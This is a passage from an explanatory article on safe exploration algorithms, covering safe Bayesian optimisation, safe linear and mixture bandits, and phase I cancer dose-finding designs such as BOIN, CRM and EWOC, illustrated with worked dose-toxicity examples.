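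The largest difference was in computing time. In the last of 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to choose the next setting, and CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. The computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the time for the weighted average grows at most linearly. The shorter time is useful for a robot that runs many trials a day. In a drug trial that waits weeks for side effects, an hour of computing hardly matters, and the larger safe set would matter more.

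### Sampling the noise or the whole function

The usual formulas require noise with a fixed scale and few extreme values. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, instead draw random noise values from a model that the user supplies and take the largest as the limit on the noise. With one measured quantity and their settings, the method needs 71 draws in the first round and 128 in the twentieth. Real noise in a given round then exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time, with 99.9% confidence.

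In a simulated test with occasional large errors, the standard method tried an unsafe setting and the new one did not. But the comparison favours the new method because it drew from the correct noise model, while the standard method used a noise scale of 0.00001, far below the real one over most of the range. The new method still needs a known RKHS norm, which was 1 in the experiments.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) also removes the norm. The user supplies a program that generates random functions like the unknown one. The method adjusts each generated function to fit the data so far, then uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as the limits. For drug doses, it would draw thousands of plausible risk curves and certify a dose only if every curve were at or below 0.30 at that dose. The curves can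 include sudden jumps, which a slope limit rules out.

The number of functions needed depends on the required confidence and the size of the grid. For 1,000 settings, the standard calculation required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of these touched the upper or lower limit anywhere, so the rest did not affect the limits. A more efficient procedure counts the functions that touch a limit and stops once that count is low enough. It generated 1,877 functions in total and gave mostly tighter limits.

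The researchers used this method to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm must keep upright. In 20 trials over a grid of 10,201 settings, the controller improved clearly and never broke its two limits on angle. Their theorem guarantees that each trial is safe with a probability of only 90%, apart from a small allowance for the random draws. That would permit about two violations in 20 trials on average, so a single run without any is encouraging but limited evidence.

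The guarantee also assumes that the real function behaves like another random draw from the user's program. A user who can't state the norm of a risk curve may find it easier to judge whether sample curves look realistic. But if the program never generates a steep rise above 60 mg, the algorithm protects against one no better than SafeOpt does with the wrong kernel. The paper leaves the effect of such mistakes to future work.

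### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Zhang and colleagues drop all assumptions about the risk function but accept some safety violations in return. Their method, Safe-BOCP, uses *online conformal prediction*, which adjusts the width of the intervals according to past mistakes. The user chooses a target for the share of trials that may be unsafe, such as at most 10%.

The algorithm keeps a score that rises by η(1 − a) after an unsafe trial and falls by ηa after a safe one, where η is a step size and a is slightly below the target rate. The score determines the multiplier b, which is 0 for a score of zero or less, 0.67 for 0.5, 1.96 for 0.95 and infinite for 1. When b is infinite, the intervals are infinitely wide and only the seed remains certified, so the next trial has to be safe.

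With 100 trials, a target of 10%, η = 2 and a starting score of zero, a is 0.086. One unsafe trial then raises the score to 1.83, and the algorithm must run five safe trials at the seed before the score falls below 1 and it can try any other setting. Because the algorithm is forced back to the seed in this way, the limit holds for any risk function, even one that no Gaussian process could describe.

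In the movie experiment, Safe-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each target. However, the method can deliberately risk unsafe recommendations as long as their share stays within the target. With b = 0, it relies on the mean prediction alone. In the dose example, the predicted risks of 80 and 120 mg after the first group were 0.18 and 0.25, so with this setting it would have certified both doses, although they are unsafe.

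This version also requires exact feedback on whether each trial was unsafe, which a single patient's outcome can't provide. A second version allows noisy feedback if the user can limit the probability of large errors, and compensates by being more cautious. In a simulated chemical reactor, the second version met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large.

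*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to trials where "safe" means not much worse than the standard treatment. The algorithm can't observe how a patient who receives the new treatment would have done on the standard one, so it estimates that outcome from earlier patients. It uses a cautious upper limit that fails with a small probability, and lowers its target to compensate. If the overall target is 5% and the limit fails 1% of the time, the new target is (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%. With four such estimates, the target falls to about 1%, so the algorithm can explore very little.

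In tests on movie ratings and a simulated chemical reaction, the method stayed within its target. Its estimates were so cautious that only a few of the violations it counted were real. The guarantee requires that earlier patients resemble the new ones, or that the weights used to adjust for the differences are correct. Avery and colleagues also warn that limiting the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

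## Starting from a known safe action: linear models and mixtures of arms

SafeOpt has to predict a whole risk curve, and its guarantee depends on constants that are hard to find. A linear model has only a short list of unknown weights, but it assumes that risk is a weighted sum of an action's features.

### Predicting risk from a few weights

Each action is a vector x of d features, such as the doses of d drugs. Its average risk is φ·x, where φ contains the unknown weights. After n trials of actions xᵢ with observed risks yᵢ, regularised least squares estimates the weights as

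φ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, where A = I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The identity matrix I keeps the estimate stable when there are few data. Around φ̂ lies a *confidence ellipsoid*, which contains every weight vector v with

(v − φ̂)ᵀA(v − φ̂) ≤ β², where β = R√( d ln((1 + nL²)/δ) ) + S.

Here R is the scale of the noise, L is the length of the longest action vector, and S is a known limit on the length of φ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every round. The lowest and highest risks that it allows for an action x are

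φ̂·x ± β√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Suppose a hospital studies combinations of two drugs and allows an average risk of up to 0.30. It has given one unit of drug A to 9,000 patients and one unit of drug B to 1,000 others. Serious side effects occurred in 10% of the first group and 15% of the second. We can use R = 0.5 because the outcomes are yes-or-no. With L² = 2, S = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, β is then about 3.04.

| Treatment | Predicted risk | Largest error | Highest plausible risk |
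|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of A | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 unit of B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 unit of A, half a unit of B | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 1 unit of each | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The pessimistic safety test certifies a full dose of A with half a dose of B as safe, although nobody has taken the two together. It rejects full doses of both, mainly because few patients have taken B, which makes the ellipsoid three times as wide in the direction of B's weight as in the direction of A's.

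The calculation assumes that the drugs don't interact. If they do, the hospital can't detect it from data on each drug alone and could certify a dangerous combination.

### Random safe trials first: Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues built their 2019 algorithm, Safe-LUCB, on this ellipsoid. Its feedback is unusual, because the algorithm observes a noisy loss but never measures risk. The same unknown weights determine both, and a known matrix converts one into the other, so data on losses also give information about risk. The algorithm works as follows:

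1. For the first T′ rounds, it picks actions at random from a starting region, which contains the actions that are safe under every weight vector of length at most S.
2. It estimates the weights and computes the confidence ellipsoid.
3. It certifies every action whose risk is within the threshold for all weight vectors in the ellipsoid.
4. It plays the certified action with the lowest loss under any weight vector in the ellipsoid, then returns to step 2.

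The dose example measures risk directly but follows the same steps. In the earlier toxicology example, the starting region would be every dose up to 20 mg.

The random phase ensures that the algorithm measures every direction. If it always played the most promising certified action, it could keep choosing similar actions and learn little about some of the weights. In one of Amani and colleagues' simulations, regret grew much faster without the random phase.

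After that phase, each round's regret has two parts. The first comes from errors in the estimated loss and also occurs in linear bandits without safety limits, where it adds up to about √T over T rounds. The second, which Amani and colleagues call the "regret of safety", arises when the certified set doesn't contain the best safe action, so the algorithm has to choose a worse one.

### The best action's distance from the limit

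Let Δ be the safety gap of the best safe action. If Δ is positive, a long enough random phase ensures that the certified set contains this action in every later round, with high probability. Leaving out a factor for the conversion matrix, a sufficient length is

T′ = 8L²β² / (vΔ²),

where v measures how much the random actions vary in the direction where they vary least. The length follows the 1/gap² rule. Since β² grows only with the logarithm of T, the random phase adds little to the total, and the regret is about √T, up to logarithmic factors.

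If Δ is zero, the algorithm may never certify the best action as safe. A longer random phase brings the certified set closer to the true safe set, but after T′ random rounds there is still a shortfall of about 1/√T′ per round. The random phase adds about T′ to the regret. The total, T′ + T/√T′, is lowest when T′ is roughly T^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

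Safe-LUCB chooses from a convex set, so the favourable case, in which the safety gap Δ is positive, can occur only if the safety limit rules out no better action. If the best safe action were below the limit and some unsafe action had a lower loss, every point on the line between them would also be available. A small step towards the unsafe action would then still be safe and would reduce the loss, so the first action wouldn't have been the best safe one. This argument doesn't apply to a finite list of arms, which doesn't include the points in between. For example, the 40 mg dose has a safety gap of 0.10 even though the limit rules out the more effective 80 mg dose.

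Safe-LUCB also requires Δ, or a lower bound on it, to set the length of the random phase. A variant called GSLUCB estimates a lower bound on Δ during the random phase and ends the phase once it is long enough for that bound. GSLUCB reduced regret in simulations, but Amani and colleagues give no separate regret bound for it. They also left open whether the T^(2/3) rate for Δ = 0 could be improved.

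### Moving towards the optimistic choice

Later algorithms that measure risk directly reach √T without knowing Δ. They rely on a known safe action and move away from it only as far as the data allow. S-COLTS, a version of the constrained Thompson sampling algorithm described earlier, used this rule in 2025. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, adapt it to feedback from a quantum computer, but the rule itself doesn't depend on quantum mechanics:

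1. The algorithm picks an optimistic candidate b, which may be unsafe.
2. It considers the actions (1 − w)a + wb on the line from the safe action a to b, where w is between 0 and 1.
3. It plays the one with the largest w that passes the pessimistic safety test.

Suppose the hospital can give any dose up to 120 mg and assumes that risk is proportional to dose. The known safe dose is 20 mg, and the candidate is 80 mg. If the data put the slope between 0.004 and 0.006 per milligram, the highest certified dose is 0.30/0.006 = 50 mg, which is halfway between the safe dose and the candidate and has a true risk of 0.25. Once the data narrow the range to between 0.0045 and 0.0055, the algorithm can go up to about 55 mg, compared with the true limit of 60 mg.

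These trials also give more information about the slope than trials at the safe dose would. With the same noise, one patient on 50 mg gives as much information as about six patients on 20 mg.

To pick the candidate, Zhang and colleagues add random errors to the estimated weights and solve the resulting problem as if the weights were correct. They use the same random vector for the reward and for every safety limit. Each draw then has at least a 16% chance of making the best safe action appear safe and at least as good as it really is, regardless of the number of limits. If each limit had its own random vector, this probability would fall exponentially with the number of limits. The algorithm repeats the draw so that at least one is likely to succeed, and keeps the candidate with the highest predicted reward. In the tenth stage, with δ = 0.05, it makes 63 draws.

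### Why a small margin is costly

Let λ again be the safe action's margin below the threshold. Suppose the candidate's pessimistic risk is e above the threshold. For the average of the two to stay within the limit, the safe action needs a weight of

1 − w = e / (e + λ).

With e = 0.05, this weight is 20% if the margin is 0.20, 50% if it is 0.05, and 83% if it is 0.01. A safe action close to the limit can offset very little extra risk, so the algorithm must stay close to that action until its estimates are precise.

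The excess e shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is the round. When e is small, the weight on the safe action is about e/λ, and over T rounds these weights add up to about √T/λ. Each unit of weight costs G, the reward gap between the safe action and the best safe one. According to Zhang and colleagues, S-COLTS has a regret of about

(1 + G/λ)√(d³T) + d²G/λ²,

up to logarithmic factors. A small margin therefore does little harm if the safe action is already almost as good as the best one. The last term covers a warm-up in which the algorithm repeats the safe action until it has confirmed that the margin is large enough. Its length also follows the 1/gap² rule, with the margin as the gap.

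Pacchiano and colleagues calculate the length of a similar warm-up for an algorithm that isn't given the risk of its safe action. For 100,000 rounds, a margin of 0.20 and unit-scale noise, the warm-up lasts between about 4,600 and 18,400 rounds.

With suitable quantum feedback, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues reduces the regret bound's growth in T from √T to a power of ln T, but the margin still affects the bound through the factor 1 + G/λ. They also prove that any algorithm that keeps every action safe with a probability of at least 75% has a regret of order G/λ on some problem with enough rounds, even if it knows λ exactly. It is still unknown whether λ also has to multiply the rest of the bound.

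An algorithm can sometimes find a safe strategy with a larger margin than the one it started with. The √T/λ rate for hard constraints in the first section assumes that the known safe strategy has the largest margin. Zuo and Stradi (2026) treat the two margins separately in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. They study a more general problem where each round can include several decisions and the losses can change arbitrarily.

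Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for the strategy that could plausibly have the largest margin. During the search, it uses the known safe strategy often enough to keep the pessimistic risk within the limit. If the largest possible margin is ρ, the algorithm finds a strategy with a margin of at least ρ/2 within about 1/(λρ) rounds. It then uses that strategy as its new starting point. The total regret is about

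√T/ρ + 1/(λρ),

and Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, λ and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, a starting margin of 0.01 and a largest margin of 0.20, √T/λ is 10,000, while the new expression is 500 + 500 = 1,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but they show how much a poor starting point can cost if the algorithm never replaces it.

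### Mixtures of separate arms

An algorithm can move gradually between doses of one drug but not between two different drugs. For separate arms like these, Pacchiano and colleagues use the random mixtures described in the first section. A mixture's average reward and risk are weighted sums of the arms' averages, so the problem is again linear.

Their algorithm, OPB, computes upper bounds for each arm after n trials:

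risk: ν̂ + h, and reward: μ̂ + (1 + 2/λ)h, where h = √( 2 ln(1/δ′) / n ).

Here μ̂ and ν̂ are the observed averages, and δ′ is the error rate for a single bound. The algorithm picks the mixture with the highest upper bound on reward among those whose upper bound on risk is within the threshold.

The reward bound is wider than the risk bound by a factor of 11 for a margin of 0.20 and 21 for a margin of 0.10. The extra width compensates for the pessimistic test, which may reject the best mixture. The algorithm can still combine that mixture with the safe arm, but the combination has a lower true reward. The wider bound ensures that the combination's upper bound is at least as high as the best mixture's true reward, so the algorithm keeps exploring in that direction. The same factor appears in the regret, which is about √(KT)/λ for K arms.

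With one safety limit, some best mixture always contains at most two arms. (With m limits, it contains at most m + 1.) The algorithm can therefore check every arm and every pair, which for four arms means ten cases. If two arms have risks νₗ below the threshold and νₕ above it, the riskier arm can have a probability of at most

(α − νₗ) / (νₕ − νₗ).

For the four doses from the first section, the best mixture gives 40 mg to half of the patients and 80 mg to the other half. Its average risk is exactly 0.30 and its average reward is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for 40 mg alone. The best mixture can include an unsafe arm, in this case 80 mg. A hospital that gives everyone 40 mg, the best safe dose, has a regret of 0.05 per patient relative to this mixture, or 500 over 10,000 patients.

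A mixture also differs from an intermediate dose with the same average risk. If risk is proportional to dose and 50 mg has a risk of 0.25, giving half of the patients 20 mg and half 80 mg has the same average risk as giving everyone 50 mg, but the patients on 80 mg face a risk of 0.40.

### Why elimination can discard half of the best mixture

Elimination methods assume that the best choice is a single arm. In the dose example, 80 mg has the highest reward, so an algorithm that eliminates by reward alone would drop 40 mg, which is half of the best mixture. If it eliminated by risk, it would drop 80 mg, the other half.

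Bollini and colleagues use this problem to argue against eliminating arms based on reward when there are safety constraints. Putting a dropped arm back later doesn't fully solve the problem, because the arm will have had too few trials, and the usual proofs for elimination methods assume that all surviving arms have had about the same number.

Cai and Kandasamy's rule, which removes an arm for low reward only if a proven safe arm has a higher one, doesn't help with mixtures either. Take three drugs and a threshold of 0.30:

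| Drug | Average reward | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| R | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Q is the best safe arm, so the rule would eventually remove P. But the best mixture is half P and half R, with an average reward of 0.70. Without P, the best option is to give R to one patient in seven and Q to the rest, for an average reward of 0.57. P is useful in a mixture because its low risk allows a larger share of R.

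Elimination fails here because the goal is different. Cai and Kandasamy's rule is still correct when the hospital has to choose a single drug.

### Soft and hard constraints on a mixture

Bollini and colleagues offer two algorithms that don't eliminate arms. Both are *replicable*, meaning that two runs on the same problem, with fresh data but the same internal random numbers, choose the same sequence of mixtures with high probability. The algorithms divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals with a random offset and replace each observed average with the midpoint of its interval, so two data sets that differ slightly usually give the same estimate.

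DEBORA-S handles soft constraints. At the start of each phase, it keeps every mixture whose *lower* bound on risk is within the threshold and picks the one with the highest upper bound on reward. It uses this mixture until any arm's trial count has doubled. With high probability, the kept set always includes the best safe mixture and shrinks towards the true safe set as data accumulate. Regret and total excess risk both grow roughly as √T.

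DEBORA-S can exceed the limit even late in a run. The predicted reward is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest on the edge of the set, where mixtures are most likely to be unsafe.

DEBORA-H, for hard constraints, starts from the same optimistic mixture but also computes its upper bound on risk, u. If u is above the threshold, the algorithm adds the known safe strategy with a weight of

(u − α) / (u − α + λ).

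This is the same formula as for moving along a line of doses. The paper defines λ as the safe strategy's risk, but the formula works only if λ is that strategy's margin. With several limits, the algorithm uses the largest weight that any of them requires.

With 20 mg as the safe strategy and no data yet, u is 1, and the formula gives the same lottery as in the first section, where seven patients in nine receive 20 mg. Suppose that the optimistic mixture is later half 40 mg and half 80 mg, with u = 0.40. The weight on 20 mg falls to 0.10/0.30, or one third, so each of the three doses goes to a third of the patients. The true average risk is then 0.23, which is safe, although a third of the patients still receive an unsafe dose.

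The regret of DEBORA-H grows as √T/λ, the same rate in T as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm. Replicability adds other factors to the bound, including K², which is 16 for four arms. The larger bound may be acceptable when others need to reproduce a trial's decisions, but replicability doesn't make the treatments safer.

### Safe on average, unsafe for some patients

Chen and colleagues object to mixtures because the limit applies only to the average. In their two-arm example from the first section, with a threshold of 0.30, the best mixture has a 30% chance of assigning each patient to the arm that harms everyone who receives it. The limit now holds in every round, but about as many patients are harmed as under a limit on the total. Under their own definition, each use of that arm adds 0.70 to the regret, so a good algorithm soon stops using it.

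Chen and colleagues' objection to mixtures is convincing for medicine, because a doctor who has learned the arms' risks knows when the draw has assigned a patient the harmful treatment and could still give the other one. A defender of mixtures could reply that before the draw, each patient has a 30% chance of harm, the same as with a single drug that harms 30% of those who take it. But nobody can tell in advance which patients the single drug will harm. Always choosing the harmless arm does lower the average reward, from 0.65 with the mixture to 0.50.

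They also compared the two approaches in simulations with four arms and a threshold of 0.50. The arms' average risks were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so only the last was unsafe. Each result is an average over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. The two mixture methods were the pessimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues and an optimistic algorithm that Agrawal and Devanur published in 2014.

In one version, each arm's average reward equalled its average risk, so the third arm was as good as an equal mixture of the second and fourth. Nothing in the mixture methods favoured the single arm, and their unsafe trials grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

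In the other version, Chen and colleagues raised the third arm's reward to 0.6, which made playing only that arm the best strategy under both definitions of safety. Their algorithm, which applies an optimistic test to single arms, still played the unsafe arm about 550 times. The mixture methods played it at least 8,000 times, or in 16% of rounds. Since the unsafe arm exceeds the threshold by 0.10, the total excess risk was about 55 for the single-arm method and at least 800 for the others. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to there being more mixtures than single arms to explore.

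The mixture methods were designed to limit the average risk of each mixture, but the test evaluates them on the risk of each arm. The best arm is also exactly at the threshold, so a pessimistic safety check can't clear it for use on its own. The difference might have been smaller if the best arm had been well below the threshold. But the result shows that these methods can keep using an unsafe arm for a long time, even when the best strategy doesn't include it.

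### Which limit fits which harm

A limit on the mixture makes sense when the harm adds up across rounds and nobody bears much of it alone. For example, the company sending app notifications in the first section can offset a few messages that drive users away with many harmless ones. A limit on each arm is more appropriate for a choice between separate drugs. When the hospital can adjust the dose, it can move gradually away from a safe dose, so that every dose it gives is safe without randomizing between doses.

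Even a limit on each arm controls only an average. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, point out that this may not be enough when higher doses also make outcomes less predictable. They limit the harm that actually occurs, and require it to stay below a threshold τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ for each patient. In their model, a patient with expected toxicity c at full dose who receives a dose of strength g, between 0 and 1, has a toxicity of g times the sum of c and random noise. A dose is acceptable if

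g·( c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ,

where κ is the scale of the noise.

Suppose τ is 0.50, c is 0.50, κ is 0.20 and δ is 0.05. A limit on the average would allow the full dose, but about half of such patients would exceed the threshold if the noise is symmetric. The stricter limit allows a strength of only about 0.51. The algorithm uses least squares to learn c from each patient's characteristics. It combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of toxicity. Its regret grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments, it caused substantially fewer violations than methods that limit the average.

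The user doesn't need to give the algorithm a safe dose, because a dose of zero is harmless in this model, and known limits on c and the noise also make a range of small doses safe from the start. The model also assumes that the noise shrinks with the dose, so a tiny dose gives as much information as a full one. That is a strong assumption, since the error of a laboratory test doesn't shrink when the patient takes less of a drug.

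The stricter limit is useful for a harm that doctors can measure on a scale, such as the level of a liver enzyme. It adds nothing for a side effect that either happens or doesn't, because keeping each patient free of it with a probability of 95% is the same as limiting the average risk to 0.05.

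## Dropping toxic doses in first-stage cancer trials

Phase I trials, the first tests of a new cancer drug in people, have to rule out toxic doses with very little data. A typical trial enrols a few dozen patients and compares about five doses. Doctors choose a *target toxicity rate*, often between 20% and 35%, and look for the *maximum tolerated dose* (MTD), the dose whose rate of serious side effects is closest to that target. They assume that toxicity rises with dose, and usually that benefit does too, so the trial looks for the right level of toxicity and doesn't measure reward separately.

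Unlike the risk threshold in the earlier sections, the target isn't an upper limit. With a target of 0.30, a dose with a risk of 0.33 can be the right answer. In the four-dose example, 40 mg and 80 mg have risks of 0.20 and 0.40, so they are equally close to the target.

Ruling out the 80 mg dose could take 738 patients, by the Hoeffding calculation in the first section. Phase I designs therefore rely on much weaker evidence, and statisticians judge them mainly by simulation. In the traditional *3+3 design*, doctors treat three patients at a time. They raise the dose if none has a serious reaction, and treat three more patients at the same dose if one does. After two reactions at a dose, they stop and take the next lower dose as the MTD. Yuan, Hess and colleagues (2016) report in *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* that 32 of the 34 phase I trials they counted in the journal *Clinical Cancer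 Research* in 2015 used this design or a close variant.

### How BOIN chooses the next dose

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) is almost as simple, but it lets the doctors choose the target and the size of each group. Liu and Yuan (2013) derived it in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* from three possible toxicity rates for the current dose: the target φ, a rate φ₁ that is clearly too low, and a rate φ₂ that is clearly too high. By default, φ₁ is 0.6φ and φ₂ is 1.4φ, so for a target of 0.30 they are 0.18 and 0.42.

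BOIN treats the three rates as equally likely beforehand. It raises the dose if the results at the current dose fit φ₁ at least as well as φ, and lowers it if they fit φ₂ better than φ. This amounts to comparing the observed rate with two fixed boundaries:

λ₁ = ln( (1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ) ) / ln( φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ)) ) = 0.236, and

λ₂ = ln( (1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂) ) / ln( φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂)) ) = 0.358.

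The trial usually starts at the lowest dose. After each group of patients, the next group gets a higher dose if the observed toxicity rate is at most 0.236, a lower dose if it is above 0.358, and the same dose otherwise. The dose therefore rises after one reaction in six patients and stays the same after two in six. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that BOIN still requires judgement, but makes it visible in the choice of φ, φ₁ and φ₂.

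At the end of the trial, BOIN uses the results from all doses to estimate each dose's toxicity rate. If a higher dose has a lower observed rate than the dose below it, BOIN averages the two so that the estimates never fall as the dose rises. It then selects the dose whose estimate is closest to the target rate.

### The elimination rule

In the four-dose example, no dose has a risk between 0.236 and 0.358. Liu and Yuan prove that BOIN's movement rule would then eventually alternate between the doses on either side of the target, here 40 mg and 80 mg. The rule uses only results from the current dose, so it would keep returning to 80 mg no matter how many patients had reacted badly there.

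To prevent this, they added a rule to BOIN that drops a dose and all higher ones once at least three patients have taken that dose and the posterior probability that its risk exceeds the target is above 0.95. If the rule drops the lowest dose, the trial ends. *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, a review by Gao, Fernandes and Klein for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the rule with a uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the trial.

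With this prior, the posterior probability after m reactions in n patients has a simple form. It equals the chance of at most m successes in n + 1 independent attempts that each succeed with probability φ. For a target of 0.30, the calculations are:

- three reactions in three patients: 1 − 0.30⁴ = 0.992, so BOIN drops the dose
- two in three: 1 − 0.30⁴ − 4 × 0.30³ × 0.70 = 0.916, so the dose stays in the trial
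- four in six: 0.971, so BOIN drops the dose.

The table shows the number of reactions that leads to each decision.

| Patients at the dose | Raise | Lower | Drop | Posterior probability when dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 or more | at least 0.992 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 3 | 4 or more | at least 0.971 |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 4 | 5 or more | at least 0.953 |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 5 or 6 | 7 or more | at least 0.982 |

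After two reactions in three patients, BOIN lowers the dose but can return to the higher one later. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial of five doses and 30 patients. Two of the first three patients on the fourth dose have serious reactions, so the trial moves down to the third. The results there are good, and the trial moves up again. By the end, 5 of the 17 patients with usable results on the fourth dose have reacted (29%), and BOIN selects that dose as the MTD. The 3+3 design would have stopped after the first two reactions at the fourth dose and selected the third.

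Because BOIN checks the rule repeatedly, 0.95 is not a 95% guarantee for the whole trial. Suppose two groups of three take a dose and BOIN checks after each group. If the dose's true risk is exactly 0.30, the chance that BOIN drops it is about 8%. For the doses in the example, the chance is 2% for 40 mg, 19% for 80 mg and 56% for 120 mg. The rule therefore drops very toxic doses fairly quickly, but often fails to drop one whose risk is only 0.10 above the target. If exactly 40% of the patients on 80 mg reacted throughout, BOIN would need more than 50 patients on that dose to drop it, more than many phase I trials enrol in total.

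Gao and colleagues also note that BOIN uses two different priors. The movement rule's prior allows only three values for the risk, while the elimination rule's prior allows any value between 0 and 1. This is harmless in practice, but it means the proof of optimal movement doesn't cover the elimination rule. *Bayesian Optimal Interval (BOIN) Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, a program by Zhou, Liu and colleagues last updated in June 2026, still includes the rule and lets the user change the limit.

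### Ruling out doses that nobody has tried

If all three patients given 80 mg react badly, BOIN drops 120 mg as well, although nobody has taken it. Dropping the untested dose requires *monotonicity*, the assumption that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. Under this assumption, if 80 mg has a 0.992 probability of exceeding the target toxicity rate, 120 mg has at least that probability.

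BOIN therefore combines elimination with a very simple model of how the doses are related, monotonicity. It tests each dose optimistically and mostly by that dose's own results. Monotonicity contains less information than SafeOpt's slope limit, because it doesn't restrict how fast risk can rise. Good results at 80 mg don't limit how much riskier 120 mg could be, and a trial using BOIN can measure that risk only by giving patients 120 mg.

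The assumption also makes it worse to drop a dose by mistake, because every higher dose is dropped too. In the arthritis simulation, the infection rate was higher at 25 mg than at 75 mg, so dropping 25 mg under this rule would also have removed the best safe arm.

In trials of two drugs together, monotonicity only partly orders the combinations by toxicity. *A Comparison of Model-Free Phase I Dose Escalation Designs* (2021) describes a version of BOIN that drops a toxic combination and every combination that must be more toxic under monotonicity. With three doses of each drug, there are nine combinations. If the combination of the two middle doses is too toxic, the rule removes it and the three combinations in which one or both doses are higher and neither is lower. It can't remove a high dose of one drug with a low dose of the other, because monotonicity doesn't determine whether that combination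 is more toxic than the middle one.

### Fitting one curve to all patients

The *continual reassessment method* (CRM), introduced in 1990, relies on a stronger model. It fits one dose–toxicity curve to all patients' results, so each result changes the estimated risk at every dose.

Before the trial, the researchers choose a *skeleton*, a list of starting guesses for the risk at each dose. In the version that Liu and Yuan tested, the risk at dose j is

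pⱼ = aⱼᶜ, with c = exp(β),

where aⱼ is the starting guess and β is the only unknown. When c is 1, the risks equal the starting guesses. A smaller c raises all of them, and a larger c lowers them. The prior for β is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.24.

Suppose the target is 0.25, and three patients have taken each of the first three doses. Nobody reacted to the first two doses, but two patients reacted to the third. With the skeleton that Liu and Yuan used, the likelihood of these results is

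(1 − 0.01ᶜ)³ × (1 − 0.08ᶜ)³ × (0.25ᶜ)² × (1 − 0.25ᶜ).

The likelihood is 0.035 for c = 1 and 0.045 for c = 0.78, so the more toxic curve fits the results better than the starting guess does. The CRM weights each value of β by its prior probability and its likelihood, then averages the risk at each dose over all values.

| Dose | Starting guess | Reactions / patients | Updated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
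| 1 | 0.01 | 0/3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0/3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.46 | not tried | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.65 | not tried | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.79 | not tried | 0.83 |

The next group receives dose 2, whose updated risk is closest to 0.25. BOIN would make the same move, because two reactions in three patients is above 0.298, its upper boundary for this target. BOIN would also keep dose 3 in the trial, because the posterior probability of excess toxicity is 0.949, just below its cutoff for dropping a dose.

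A poor skeleton can slow the search or stop it at the wrong dose. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives the example of starting guesses of 0.01, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 with a target of 0.20. The large jump after the second dose tends to keep the algorithm at that dose, even if the true MTD is higher. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, explain that the method can still find the MTD reliably when its one-parameter curve gives wrong estimates for doses far from the MTD.

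### Protecting patients from the curve's mistakes

A curve fitted to few data can lead to dangerous jumps in dose. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² per day, and a target risk of 0.33. After three patients had taken the lowest dose without a serious reaction, the CRM selected the highest dose for the next group. The investigators refused and gave 3 mg/m² instead, and one of three patients had a serious reaction. The trial ended after 18 patients, with 5 mg/m² as the MTD and an estimated risk of 0.36 at that dose. The estimated risk at the highest dose was 0.53, so the investigators were probably right to be cautious.

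Most versions of the CRM therefore add safeguards. Trials usually start at a low dose and don't skip untried doses on the way up. Some also forbid raising the dose immediately after a patient reacts badly. Wheeler and colleagues recommend stopping the trial if there is a high probability, such as 90%, that even the lowest dose's risk of toxicity exceeds the target. A more cautious version chooses the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target without exceeding it.

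*Escalation with overdose control* (EWOC) chooses the highest dose whose posterior probability of exceeding the MTD is at most a set limit, usually 25%. This safety test is pessimistic, though lenient, while BOIN's elimination rule is optimistic. In the worked example, the probability that dose 3 exceeds the target is about 0.75, so EWOC with a 25% limit would not choose it, but BOIN would not drop it either, because its rule requires a probability of 95%.

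With a uniform prior on its toxicity rate and a target rate of 0.30, an untried dose has a 0.70 probability of being too toxic. EWOC, like SafeOpt, therefore has to predict an untried option's risk from results at other options, which here are doses.

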